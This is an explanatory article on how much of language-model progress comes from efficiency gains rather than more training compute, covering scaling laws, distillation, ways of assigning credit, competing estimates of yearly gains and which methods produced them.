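# How much efficiency gains contribute to AI progress, and which labs and countries they come from

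## What is an efficiency gain, and what does it mean to give someone credit for it?

Developers improve large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by using more computing power for training and by finding methods that get more out of it. The research group Epoch AI calls gains from better methods *software progress* and includes both better algorithms and better training data. Many researchers call the same thing "algorithmic progress". How much software progress has contributed matters for forecasting AI, and now also for comparing countries. Chinese companies release models that trail the American leaders by months, with less computing power behind them. This *capability lag* is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. Observers have attributed the short lag to Chinese engineering, to training on American models' outputs, and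 to the ease of following a leader.

### How developers train a model

*Compute* means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train or run a model. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out a simple way to count. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward one. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

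training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A *mixture of experts* model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the count includes only those parameters.

Most of this arithmetic traditionally went into *pre-training*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Researchers measure its errors with a number called the loss, where lower is better. *Post-training* then shapes the model with examples and rewards. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete recipe for it. The model first learns to imitate good answers, then trains on pairs of answers in which one is preferable. The last step is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose answers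 a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and earns a reward only when the answer is correct. RLVR raised the largest Tülu 3 model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 59.9% to 67.3%. Developers publish little about post-training compute, so most public estimates of training compute describe pre-training.

### The curve, and what it means to shift it

Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls as a power law of training compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. Each doubling of compute therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, which is a cut of about 3.4% regardless of the starting amount of compute.

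Few users care about loss, so researchers often put capability on the vertical axis instead. That requires a scale that outlasts any single benchmark, since models soon score close to full marks on each new one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and fits both to the formula

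score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1 and α sets how steeply a benchmark's scores rise. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that never took the same test can then sit on one scale, and the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) applies the same approach to continuously updated data. A single number does flatten real differences. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

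Now put training compute on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and capability on the vertical. Models that share a method lie along a rising line. Epoch AI pictures an efficiency gain as a shift of that line to the left: the same height for less compute. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁵ operations to reach some level of capability, and a better way of filtering the training data gets it there with 5 × 10²⁴. The method halves the compute, so the *training efficiency gain* is 2×. The developer can take the saving and train an equally good model for half the compute. Or it can spend the full 10²⁵ and get a model that would have cost 2 × 10²⁵ under the old method. In the second case its *effective compute* has doubled, though it has bought no new chips:

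effective compute = efficiency gain × physical training compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention. Gains multiply, so a 2× method and a 3× method together give 6× if neither interferes with the other.

Stating gains in compute shows their practical value more clearly than stating them in loss. On the 2020 curve, a 2× gain lowers the loss by only 3.4%, but it can halve the compute a training run needs. However, converting loss to compute also magnifies errors. With an exponent of 0.05, a 1% error in measured loss becomes an error of about 22% in compute, which is one reason to treat precise-looking efficiency figures with some suspicion.

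The picture of a line sliding sideways is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some changes make the line steeper as well. A gain that grows with training compute like this is called *scale-dependent*. When researchers follow one fixed height on the graph over time, they measure *catch-up progress*, the fall in the compute needed to match what someone has already achieved. Estimates of its speed vary widely.

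### Cheap to train and cheap to run

An *inference efficiency gain* is the factor by which the compute or cost of running a finished model of fixed capability falls. It can rise while the training efficiency gain falls. Suppose a model half the size of the one above, which had 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, reaches the same capability after training on 30 trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter, the smaller model needs half the compute for each token it writes, an inference gain of 2×, but its training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 6 × 10²⁴, or 50% more. Developers make this trade on purpose, and Kaplan and colleagues already noted in 2020 that researchers typically train smaller models for longer than would make the best use of training compute. A low price for using a model is therefore weak evidence that its developer trained it cheaply.

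### Two meanings of distillation

A developer can also train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers call this *distillation*, but they use the word for two procedures that need different kinds of access to the teacher.

The strict sense of distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A network that labels images gives a probability to every label, including the wrong ones. For a picture of a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". These small probabilities contain information about how the teacher generalises that the label "BMW" alone does not, so the student learns to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 after ordinary training,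 but 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. For a language model, the equivalent is matching the teacher's probability for every token in its vocabulary, at every position in the text.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, removed the need for a probability at every word. For machine translation, they had the teacher translate the training sentences, then trained the student on those translations as if they were the correct answers. People now use "distillation" even more loosely. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, says that in everyday use the term means using a stronger model's outputs to teach a weaker one, and suggests that "synthetic data" would describe the practice better.

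Customers who use a company's model through a commercial interface send text and receive text back, so they can train only on text. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, a customer can request probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Vocabularies are far larger than that. The models in the 2020 scaling study, for example, chose among 50,257 tokens. Anthropic offers a version of its interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it ignores requests for probabilities and always leaves that field empty. Companies also withhold much of the text their models write. Current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI does not return this reasoning to customers, while Anthropic can return a summary. Researchers call learning from text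 alone *black-box* distillation, and *SODA* (2026) describes plain training on the teacher's text as the dominant approach to it.

Anyone who can run the teacher can read every probability it produces. Outsiders can do this with an *open-weight model*, whose parameters are free to download, and companies do it with their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained separate specialists for its V4 model, then merged them into one student by training it on the probabilities they assigned to text the student had written.

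Distillation makes efficiency gains harder to measure. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual convention counts only the student's compute, which makes this a gain of roughly 33×. Including the teacher brings the total to 103% of the compute used to train the teacher alone, so distillation saves compute only if someone was going to train the teacher anyway. A lab that learns from a competitor's model does save compute, but the field as a whole has still used the compute that trained the teacher. Distillation also differs from a better algorithm because, by itself, it mainly helps a developer reach levels of capability that a larger model has already reached.

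### Three ways to give credit

Someone who says that a lab owes its success to a method, to chips or to a competitor's model may be making any of three claims. The claim may be about the *share of progress*, meaning how much of an improvement came from compute, algorithms or data. It may be about *invention*, meaning who came up with the method. Or it may be about *counterfactual dependence*, meaning what the lab would have achieved without that method, those chips or that model.

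An invented example shows how these differ. Two labs, Alder and Birch, start the year level. Alder devises a training method with a 4× efficiency gain and publishes it. Over the year, Alder's training compute also grows 4×. Birch has more money, so its compute grows 16×. When Alder's method appears, Birch adopts it and drops a method it was developing that would have given a 2× gain. Because gains multiply, they are easiest to count in doublings.

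| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in physical compute | 4× (2 doublings) | 16× (4 doublings) |
| Gain from Alder's method | 4× (2 doublings) | 4× (2 doublings) |
| Growth in effective compute | 16× (4 doublings) | 64× (6 doublings) |
| Method's share of progress | one half | one third |
| Credit for inventing the method | all | none |
| Progress lost without the method | 2 of 4 doublings | 1 of 6 doublings |

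Alder did all the inventing but finished two doublings behind Birch. A third of Birch's progress came from Alder's method, and none came from inventions of its own. If the method had never existed, Birch would have lost only a sixth of its total progress, because its own substitute was nearly ready. At Birch's pace of six doublings a year, that loss amounts to two months. With no substitute, it would have lost four months.

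The shares in the table are less reliable than they look. They add up when measured in doublings, but benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, so the number of points a change adds depends on the starting score. Suppose Birch would have scored 10% with neither change, 27% with the method alone, 55% with the extra compute alone and 80% with both. The method adds 17 points if we count it first and 25 if we count it last. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues handled this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average each change's contribution over the possible orders. For Birch, the method's average contribution is 21 of the 70 points gained, or 30%.

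The answer also depends on which models are compared. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) splits differences between models into compute, progress that all developers share, the developer's own technology, and factors specific to each model. Compute dominates among the most capable models, but methods count for much more in explaining how small models came to match older, larger ones.

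Checking dates often isn't enough to settle who invented a method. Hinton and colleagues gave distillation its name, but they credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. Some methods also become useful only at larger scale. Epoch AI points out that training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time at the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, even if someone had already had the idea. One lab can think of a method first and another can be the first with enough compute to make it useful, and both have a fair claim to credit.

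Dependence is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the method. Epoch AI notes that records of released models do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its day. Finding out would require running the experiment. The shares in a decomposition are a poor substitute for measuring dependence. Ho and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that the Transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use, may have made it worthwhile to spend so much more on compute. If so, part of the progress that a decomposition attributes to compute depended on an algorithm.

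Public arguments often switch from one kind of credit to another. Interconnects says that distillation can help a lab catch up faster than it otherwise would. This is a claim about dependence, and counting the text the lab collected cannot settle it. Mertens and colleagues make a similar switch when they infer from compute's large share at the frontier that developers without enough of it are likely to fall behind. They may well be right, but they assume that a developer short of chips could not close the gap with methods that better-supplied labs never needed to look for.

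## How much of AI progress comes from efficiency and how much from more compute?

To divide AI progress between compute and efficiency, we need to know how fast developers add training compute and how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. Researchers know the first rate fairly well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of running estimates updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for the most compute-intensive models. Researchers disagree about the second rate, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. Efficiency would account for about two-fifths of progress at the low end of that range and about seven-tenths at the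 high end.

### Two ways to estimate the rate

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI surveyed the estimates in the organization's newsletter and sorted them by method. Ho calls the simpler method "lines on a graph". A researcher chooses a narrow band of capability, finds the first model that reached it, and then picks out each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. On a graph of compute against release date, these models form a falling line. Suppose the first model in a band took 10²⁵ operations in January 2023, another took 2 × 10²⁴ a year later, and a third took 4 × 10²³ a year after that. The line falls by a factor of 5 each year, which is an efficiency gain of 5× a year.

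The method needs hardly any theory, but it does need several models in the same band with known training compute, and there are rarely more than a handful. With so few models, a coincidence in release dates can determine the estimated rate of improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. No company's methods improved that fast. The figure is so high because two companies that had used very different amounts of compute to get similar results happened to release their models close together.

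The slope also measures catch-up progress, because the line starts only once a developer has reached the band. Followers know that the level is reachable, and they may be able to train on the leader's outputs. The slope is the right measure for a government that wants to know how soon smaller developers could afford a dangerous capability, but it is a poorer guide to how much improved methods contributed to the leader's own progress.

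The alternative is to write an equation that links performance to compute and date, and fit it to all the models at once. Ho calls this "fancy statistics". It makes better use of sparse data because it can include models whose capability no other model matches. The drawback is that if the equation is wrong, the estimated rate will be wrong too, and the error bars won't necessarily reflect that.

### The historical baseline

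The best-known estimate of this statistical kind is the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. It starts from a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

loss = E + P / N^α + Q / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second and third terms are the extra error from the model's finite size and from the finite amount of training text, respectively. P and Q set how large these errors are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

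The date appears nowhere in that equation. Ho and colleagues brought it in by supposing that better methods make each parameter and each token go further, by a constant percentage every year:

effective parameters = N × e^(g × t)

effective data = D × e^(h × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are yearly growth rates. Putting these quantities in place of N and D gives the augmented scaling law:

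loss = E + P / (N × e^(g × t))^α + Q / (D × e^(h × t))^β

In the fit, a 2022 model can have a lower loss than a 2018 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, and the difference is attributed to methods. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, better methods alone make effective compute grow at the rate g + h. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss therefore halves every ln(2) / (g + h) years.

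The team collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models itself. It could use the 231 that had a known date, size, amount of training data and loss on one of three standard text collections. These date from 2012 to 2023 and span eight orders of magnitude of training compute. The main analysis includes at most three models from any one paper, to keep a research group with many similar models from dominating the results. The team then compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. The version it chose drops E because the data were too limited to estimate it precisely.

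In that version, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which later writers usually round to 3×. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, so a good part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of equation. Ho's 2026 survey keeps the central figure of 3× but reports an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year, recalculated on updated data.

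In the first of two estimates, Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in efficiency gains. On that trend, better methods between 2014 and 2023 would have had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute. Physical compute, which doubled roughly every six months, grew about a million-fold over the same period. Together, the two would have raised effective compute about 22-billion-fold. Measured in doublings, physical compute accounted for 58% of that increase and better methods for 42%.

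The other way of dividing the credit applies Shapley values to the fitted equation, and it attributes more to compute. Scaling up models and datasets accounts for 60–95% of the improvement in predicting text, and better methods account for 5–40%. Methods contributed about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to an improved 2016 one, but only about 13% from a 2018 Transformer to DeepMind's 2021 Gopher. The team's preferred explanation for the drop is that spending on compute rose sharply after 2018, because methods show no clear slowdown at that point.

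The 2024 paper acknowledges several limitations. No pair of models in its data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000×, so that figure is an extrapolation. Developers introduced better methods and larger models at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The equation also combines the effects of better algorithms and better training text. The paper deliberately covers only pre-training, so it is a reasonable baseline for the period before developers put serious effort into training models to reason, but it reveals little about progress since then.

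### Estimates from newer models

Most later estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper of 2025 uses the capability scale behind the ECI in place of loss, which lets it cover recent models and some of the effects of post-training. It relates capability to training compute F by

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where k is the gain in capability from more compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Estimating both from the same mixed collection of models would invite the old confusion between compute and methods. The team therefore took k from families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. Only three families had enough data: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, all open-weight models from Meta, with four models in each. Their average k is 0.168.

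With k fixed, b can be calculated for every model whose training compute is known. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is then e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6×. The team excluded distilled models because the compute of their final training run understates the compute that went into them.

The weak link is k. It sits in the denominator of an exponent, so small differences matter a great deal. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year; Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 came out so differently. They also reran the analysis with other choices:

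| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate: slope from three Llama families, no distilled models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Same, but following the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Distilled models included | 5× | 2× to 40× |
| Slope from all models together | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
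| Lines on a graph, ten capability bands | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

The 2.7× in the fourth row has a known bias. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a slope fitted to all of them overstates the effect of compute by including some of the effect of better methods. The regression in the next row includes the date to reduce this bias, but compute and date rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. Including distilled models barely changes the result, which is a little surprising if distillation explains the fast estimates. This is weak evidence against that explanation, though, because companies often don't disclose which models they distilled.

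Scher's estimate of catch-up progress, published in December 2025 and listed in the survey for Epoch AI, is higher. Scher drew lines on a graph for models released between 2023 and 2025. The median across capability bands was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. One band with a slope of about 30,000× a year helps explain the gap, since an outlier affects an average much more than a median. Scher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. An estimate of catch-up progress properly includes distilled models, so the 60× figure doesn't measure how fast leading labs invent better methods.

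In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving by "maybe ~4x/year". His team had published a figure of 1.68× in 2020. He says companies reach such a rate through many small improvements of about 1.2×, some of about 2× and an occasional one of about 10×. Amodei can see data that outsiders cannot, but he doesn't explain how he reached the figure, and he uses it to argue that DeepSeek's low training cost was on trend. The figure also seems to include better hardware. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Dividing 4× by that leaves about 2.7× for software, which matches the historical baseline.

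Ho's best guess in the February 2026 survey is that training efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, counting all training compute including post-training. Ho warns that this guess might change from day to day, and relies on several imperfect methods agreeing that the gain is "several times per year". A simpler estimate compares two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Based on how MMLU scores rise with compute, Ho estimates a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

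The estimates have not converged since. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four of them and estimated that software improves about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. The pooled figure gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model, so it isn't directly comparable to Ho's 10×.

### Why the estimates disagree

The most obvious reason is missing data. An estimate requires a model's release date, capability and training compute, but companies often keep training compute secret. Researchers can use only open-weight models and a few others whose compute outsiders can make a decent guess at. As a result, the slope for the entire industry came to depend on twelve models from Meta.

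The historical baseline excludes post-training. Newer estimates include some of its benefits, because benchmark scores reflect everything a developer did to a model, but the compute figures paired with those scores mostly cover pre-training. If a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and outsiders count only the pre-training, the model looks more efficient than it is. Ho's survey lists estimated gains of 5× to 30× from individual post-training techniques, and roughly 10× from the first reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks.

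Some of the difference may be real acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. An average over 2012 to 2023 could therefore be accurate for that period but too low for 2026. The two explanations are hard to separate because post-training compute grew at the same time as reasoning models developed.

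Developers also aim at benchmarks. If they train for the tests, newer models will look better than they are, and the measured gain will be too high. The *Rosetta Stone* paper checks for this by comparing benchmarks that leading labs have publicly reported, and so had reason to optimise for, with benchmarks that none of them had reported. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, a difference that was not statistically significant. For comparison, the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year. The result suggests a modest distortion, but the check can't detect a general drift towards tasks that are easy to test, which would raise scores on both groups.

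Even with perfect data, researchers would have to decide which comparison to make. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) discusses how to measure the improvement between 2020 and 2024. One measure is how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance, and the other is how much less the 2024 methods need to match 2020 performance. If the newer methods gain more from scale, the first number is larger. Catch-up estimates use the second measure, so they could understate progress at the frontier, although followers' access to the leader's outputs biases these estimates in the opposite direction.

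The most serious objection concerns the equation itself. The augmented scaling law gives every lab the same quality of methods on the same date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can't be right, and that the error needn't average out. Labs know roughly how good their methods are when they decide how large a model to train. Keeping only the data term, Whitfill's version of the law amounts to

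ln(loss) = constant − β × (ln(D) + h × t + ε)

where ε is how far a lab's methods are above or below the average for that date. Ho and colleagues' equation has no ε, so its effects end up in the estimates of β and h.

The direction of the error depends on how labs behave. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to data, so it underestimates progress in methods. But suppose a lab with excellent methods can beat its rivals with a modest dataset and so doesn't use a larger one, while weaker labs use more data to keep up. Models trained on more data then perform hardly better than the rest. The fit therefore underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the fall in loss over the years to better methods.

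β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the method fixed but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit, which hints that the second story applies. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. Correcting the whole baseline for this would reduce the gain from 2.7× a year to about 12%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation, and the 2024 paper attributes the low β to the scale of the models in its dataset. In simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates, Whitfill set true progress at 45% a year. The method estimated 93% when better labs tended to use less data, and 16.5% when they tended to use more. Those errors are serious but well short of a factor of nine, and their size depends on the assumed differences between labs.

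A gain of 12% a year is hard to believe because it compounds to less than 2× over five years, far too little to explain how gpt-oss-20b outperforms GPT-3 on the same compute. Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because researchers choose the method and the compute themselves, and those in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolate to about 2.1× a year. The *Rosetta Stone* paper partly addresses the objection by taking the slope from within model families, since all the models in a family share one lab's methods. Still, the objection shows that the interval around the original 8.4 months was too narrow, and a rate below 2× a year is plausible for pre-training.

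### From a yearly rate to a share

The equation from the *Rosetta Stone* paper shows how to turn a yearly rate into a share of progress. If training compute grows by a factor C in a year, capability rises by k × ln(C). If better methods bring an efficiency gain of A, capability rises by a further k × ln(A). Dividing the second by the total makes k cancel out:

efficiency's share = ln(A) / (ln(A) + ln(C))

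If compute grows 4× a year, as Ho and colleagues assumed for the period up to 2023, and efficiency improves 3× a year, efficiency accounts for about 44% of progress (ln(3) / (ln(3) + ln(4)) = 1.10 / 2.48). If efficiency improves 10× a year, its share is about 62%. Both shares are slightly lower if compute grows 5× a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Share if compute grows 4× a year | Share if compute grows 5× a year |
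|---|---|---|
| 2× | 33% | 30% |
| 3× | 44% | 41% |
| 4× | 50% | 46% |
| 6× | 56% | 53% |
| 10× | 62% | 59% |
| 16× | 67% | 63% |
| 60× | 75% | 72% |

Because efficiency's share of progress is calculated with logarithms, it varies much less than the estimates of the yearly efficiency gain. Those estimates range from 2× to 60×, but the share ranges only from about a third to about three-quarters. Total growth in effective compute is far more sensitive to the estimate used. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively puts it at about 10× a year, but combining 5× compute growth with Ho's guess of a 10× efficiency gain would make it 50×.

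Other approaches give similar shares. The *Rosetta Stone* paper estimates that capability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, which is 54% of the total rise of 0.55. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured capability by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. They attributed 46% of the growth in that length to software, and Tadepalli uses a range of 31% to 71% around that figure. The lowest result comes from Mertens and colleagues, who found compute growth of nearly 5,000× at the frontier and a gain of only 7.5× from methods that all developers share. The formula gives those shared methods 19%, which leaves out gains from methods that each developer kept to itself.

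These figures suggest a roughly even split, with compute probably contributing more until 2023 and efficiency possibly contributing more since. A more exact number depends on the formula's assumptions that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and that A and C describe the same models over the same period. A catch-up rate of 60×, measured on followers, therefore does not belong in a calculation about the frontier.

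The formula also treats efficiency and compute as independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that an efficiency gain is interchangeable with extra compute only if the gain is the same size at every scale. To the extent that gains depend on scale, developers would not have achieved part of what the formula counts as efficiency without also buying more chips.

Finally, C usually covers only the compute that outsiders can estimate, and this matters more now than it did in 2023. Reasoning models use more reinforcement learning and write much longer answers than earlier models, and if C leaves out the compute for either, the formula counts its benefits as efficiency. Suppose compute was growing 5× a year and efficiency 3×, so effective compute grew 15×. If the pace of progress then doubled, effective compute would have to grow 15 × 15 = 225× a year, and with compute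 still growing 5×, efficiency would have to grow 45×. Efficiency may have jumped like this when reasoning models arrived, but some of the apparent jump could be compute that C left out.

Evidence from inside a company can help separate efficiency gains from added compute. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of progress at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3× or 3×, and its estimate fell to 1.4× when it included other labs' models.

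## What are the training gains made of?

Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain measure how fast the required compute falls, but they don't identify which improvements caused the fall. The totals can be hard to believe. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the 2026 survey described above, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, even though the two models have broadly similar designs. Researchers have tried to explain such totals with methods that help more at larger scale, better training data, and hardware work that some estimates may count twice.

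### What individual methods contribute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tries to reconstruct from its parts the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated in 2024. The team began with ablations on a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one component of a modern model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

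| Newer component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main computation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.7× to 1.9× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position instead of the original encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer, instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05× |

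The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once, efficiency fell by 1.33×, much less than the roughly 3.4× predicted by multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Old parts work better together, so reverting components one at a time exaggerates how much each newer one contributes.

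Everything the team tested, including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, added up to a 6.3× gain. For improvements that are hard to test on such small models, the team used other researchers' estimates of about 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 60×, which left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

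### An advantage that grows with compute

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) preceded the Transformer. It reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer can draw directly on any earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at eight sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 11 million for the LSTM. They used the same kind of web text for both and put equal effort into tuning each.

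By Ho's reading of the results, the Transformer was 6.3× more efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26× more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew with compute. On the graph, the line for a Transformer with the older components is almost parallel to the line for the modern one, which means the newer components improved efficiency by about the same factor at each scale.

A little algebra shows why a steeper line matters so much. Call the part of the loss that training can still remove the excess loss, and let C be training compute:

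LSTM: excess loss = a × C^(−x)

Transformer: excess loss = b × C^(−y), with y larger than x

Setting the two equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with C. It is proportional to C^(y/x). Dividing by C gives the efficiency gain:

gain = constant × C^(y/x − 1)

Because y is larger than x, the gain grows with scale for as long as both power laws hold. If y and x were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

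### The Chinchilla correction

The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about model size. A developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers use most of any extra compute for a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

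A DeepMind team tested this advice by training more than 400 models. The team concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, more than seven points above Gopher, and cost much less to run.

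Under the 2020 advice, the number of training tokens per parameter falls to about a third with each tenfold increase in compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, puts the best ratio at about 20. A developer who started at 20 and followed the advice would be near 7 after one tenfold increase and near 2 after a second. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on 1 to 2 tokens per parameter. Later research traced the mistake partly to the small models in the 2020 study and to how it counted parameters.

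The mistake wastes more compute at larger scales. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that correcting it cut the compute needed to train the largest models of the time by a factor of 2 to 4. Gundlach and colleagues put the saving at 3.7× for 2023 and nearly 10× for 2025. The 2025 figure is somewhat artificial, because it compares current practice with advice that developers had dropped years earlier.

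### How much the extrapolation explains

To compare their results with the 22,000× estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated them to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 level on a trend for notable AI models and well below the largest training runs. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for 725×, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7×, and the gains that don't depend on scale for 2.6×. These multiply to about 6,930×, the total in the paper's 2026 conference abstract. Scale-dependent changes account for close to 90% of that total, measured in doublings. The remaining factor of about three between this total and the 22,000× estimate could come from data selection, tokenizers or many small innovations that the team did not test.

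A later version of the paper lowers the Transformer's contribution to 352× and the total to 3,360×, with a range from 485× to 35,860× under different assumptions. The range is wide because the team had to extrapolate so far. Ho points out that the experiments ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ operations, and those on LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷, so reaching 10²³ means extending the lines by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, a gain that grows with compute as C^0.34 increases 50-fold, while one that grows as C^0.25 increases only 18-fold. A small error in the measured slopes could therefore account for a large part of the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers.

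Other evidence on the size of the Transformer's advantage is mixed. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated it at only 7.2×, with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×, but they assumed that both designs improve with scale at the same rate, so their method could not detect a widening gap. A 2021 study of speech models found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. When Ho and colleagues built their capability scale in 2025, they had too little data to test for scale dependence and assumed there was none.

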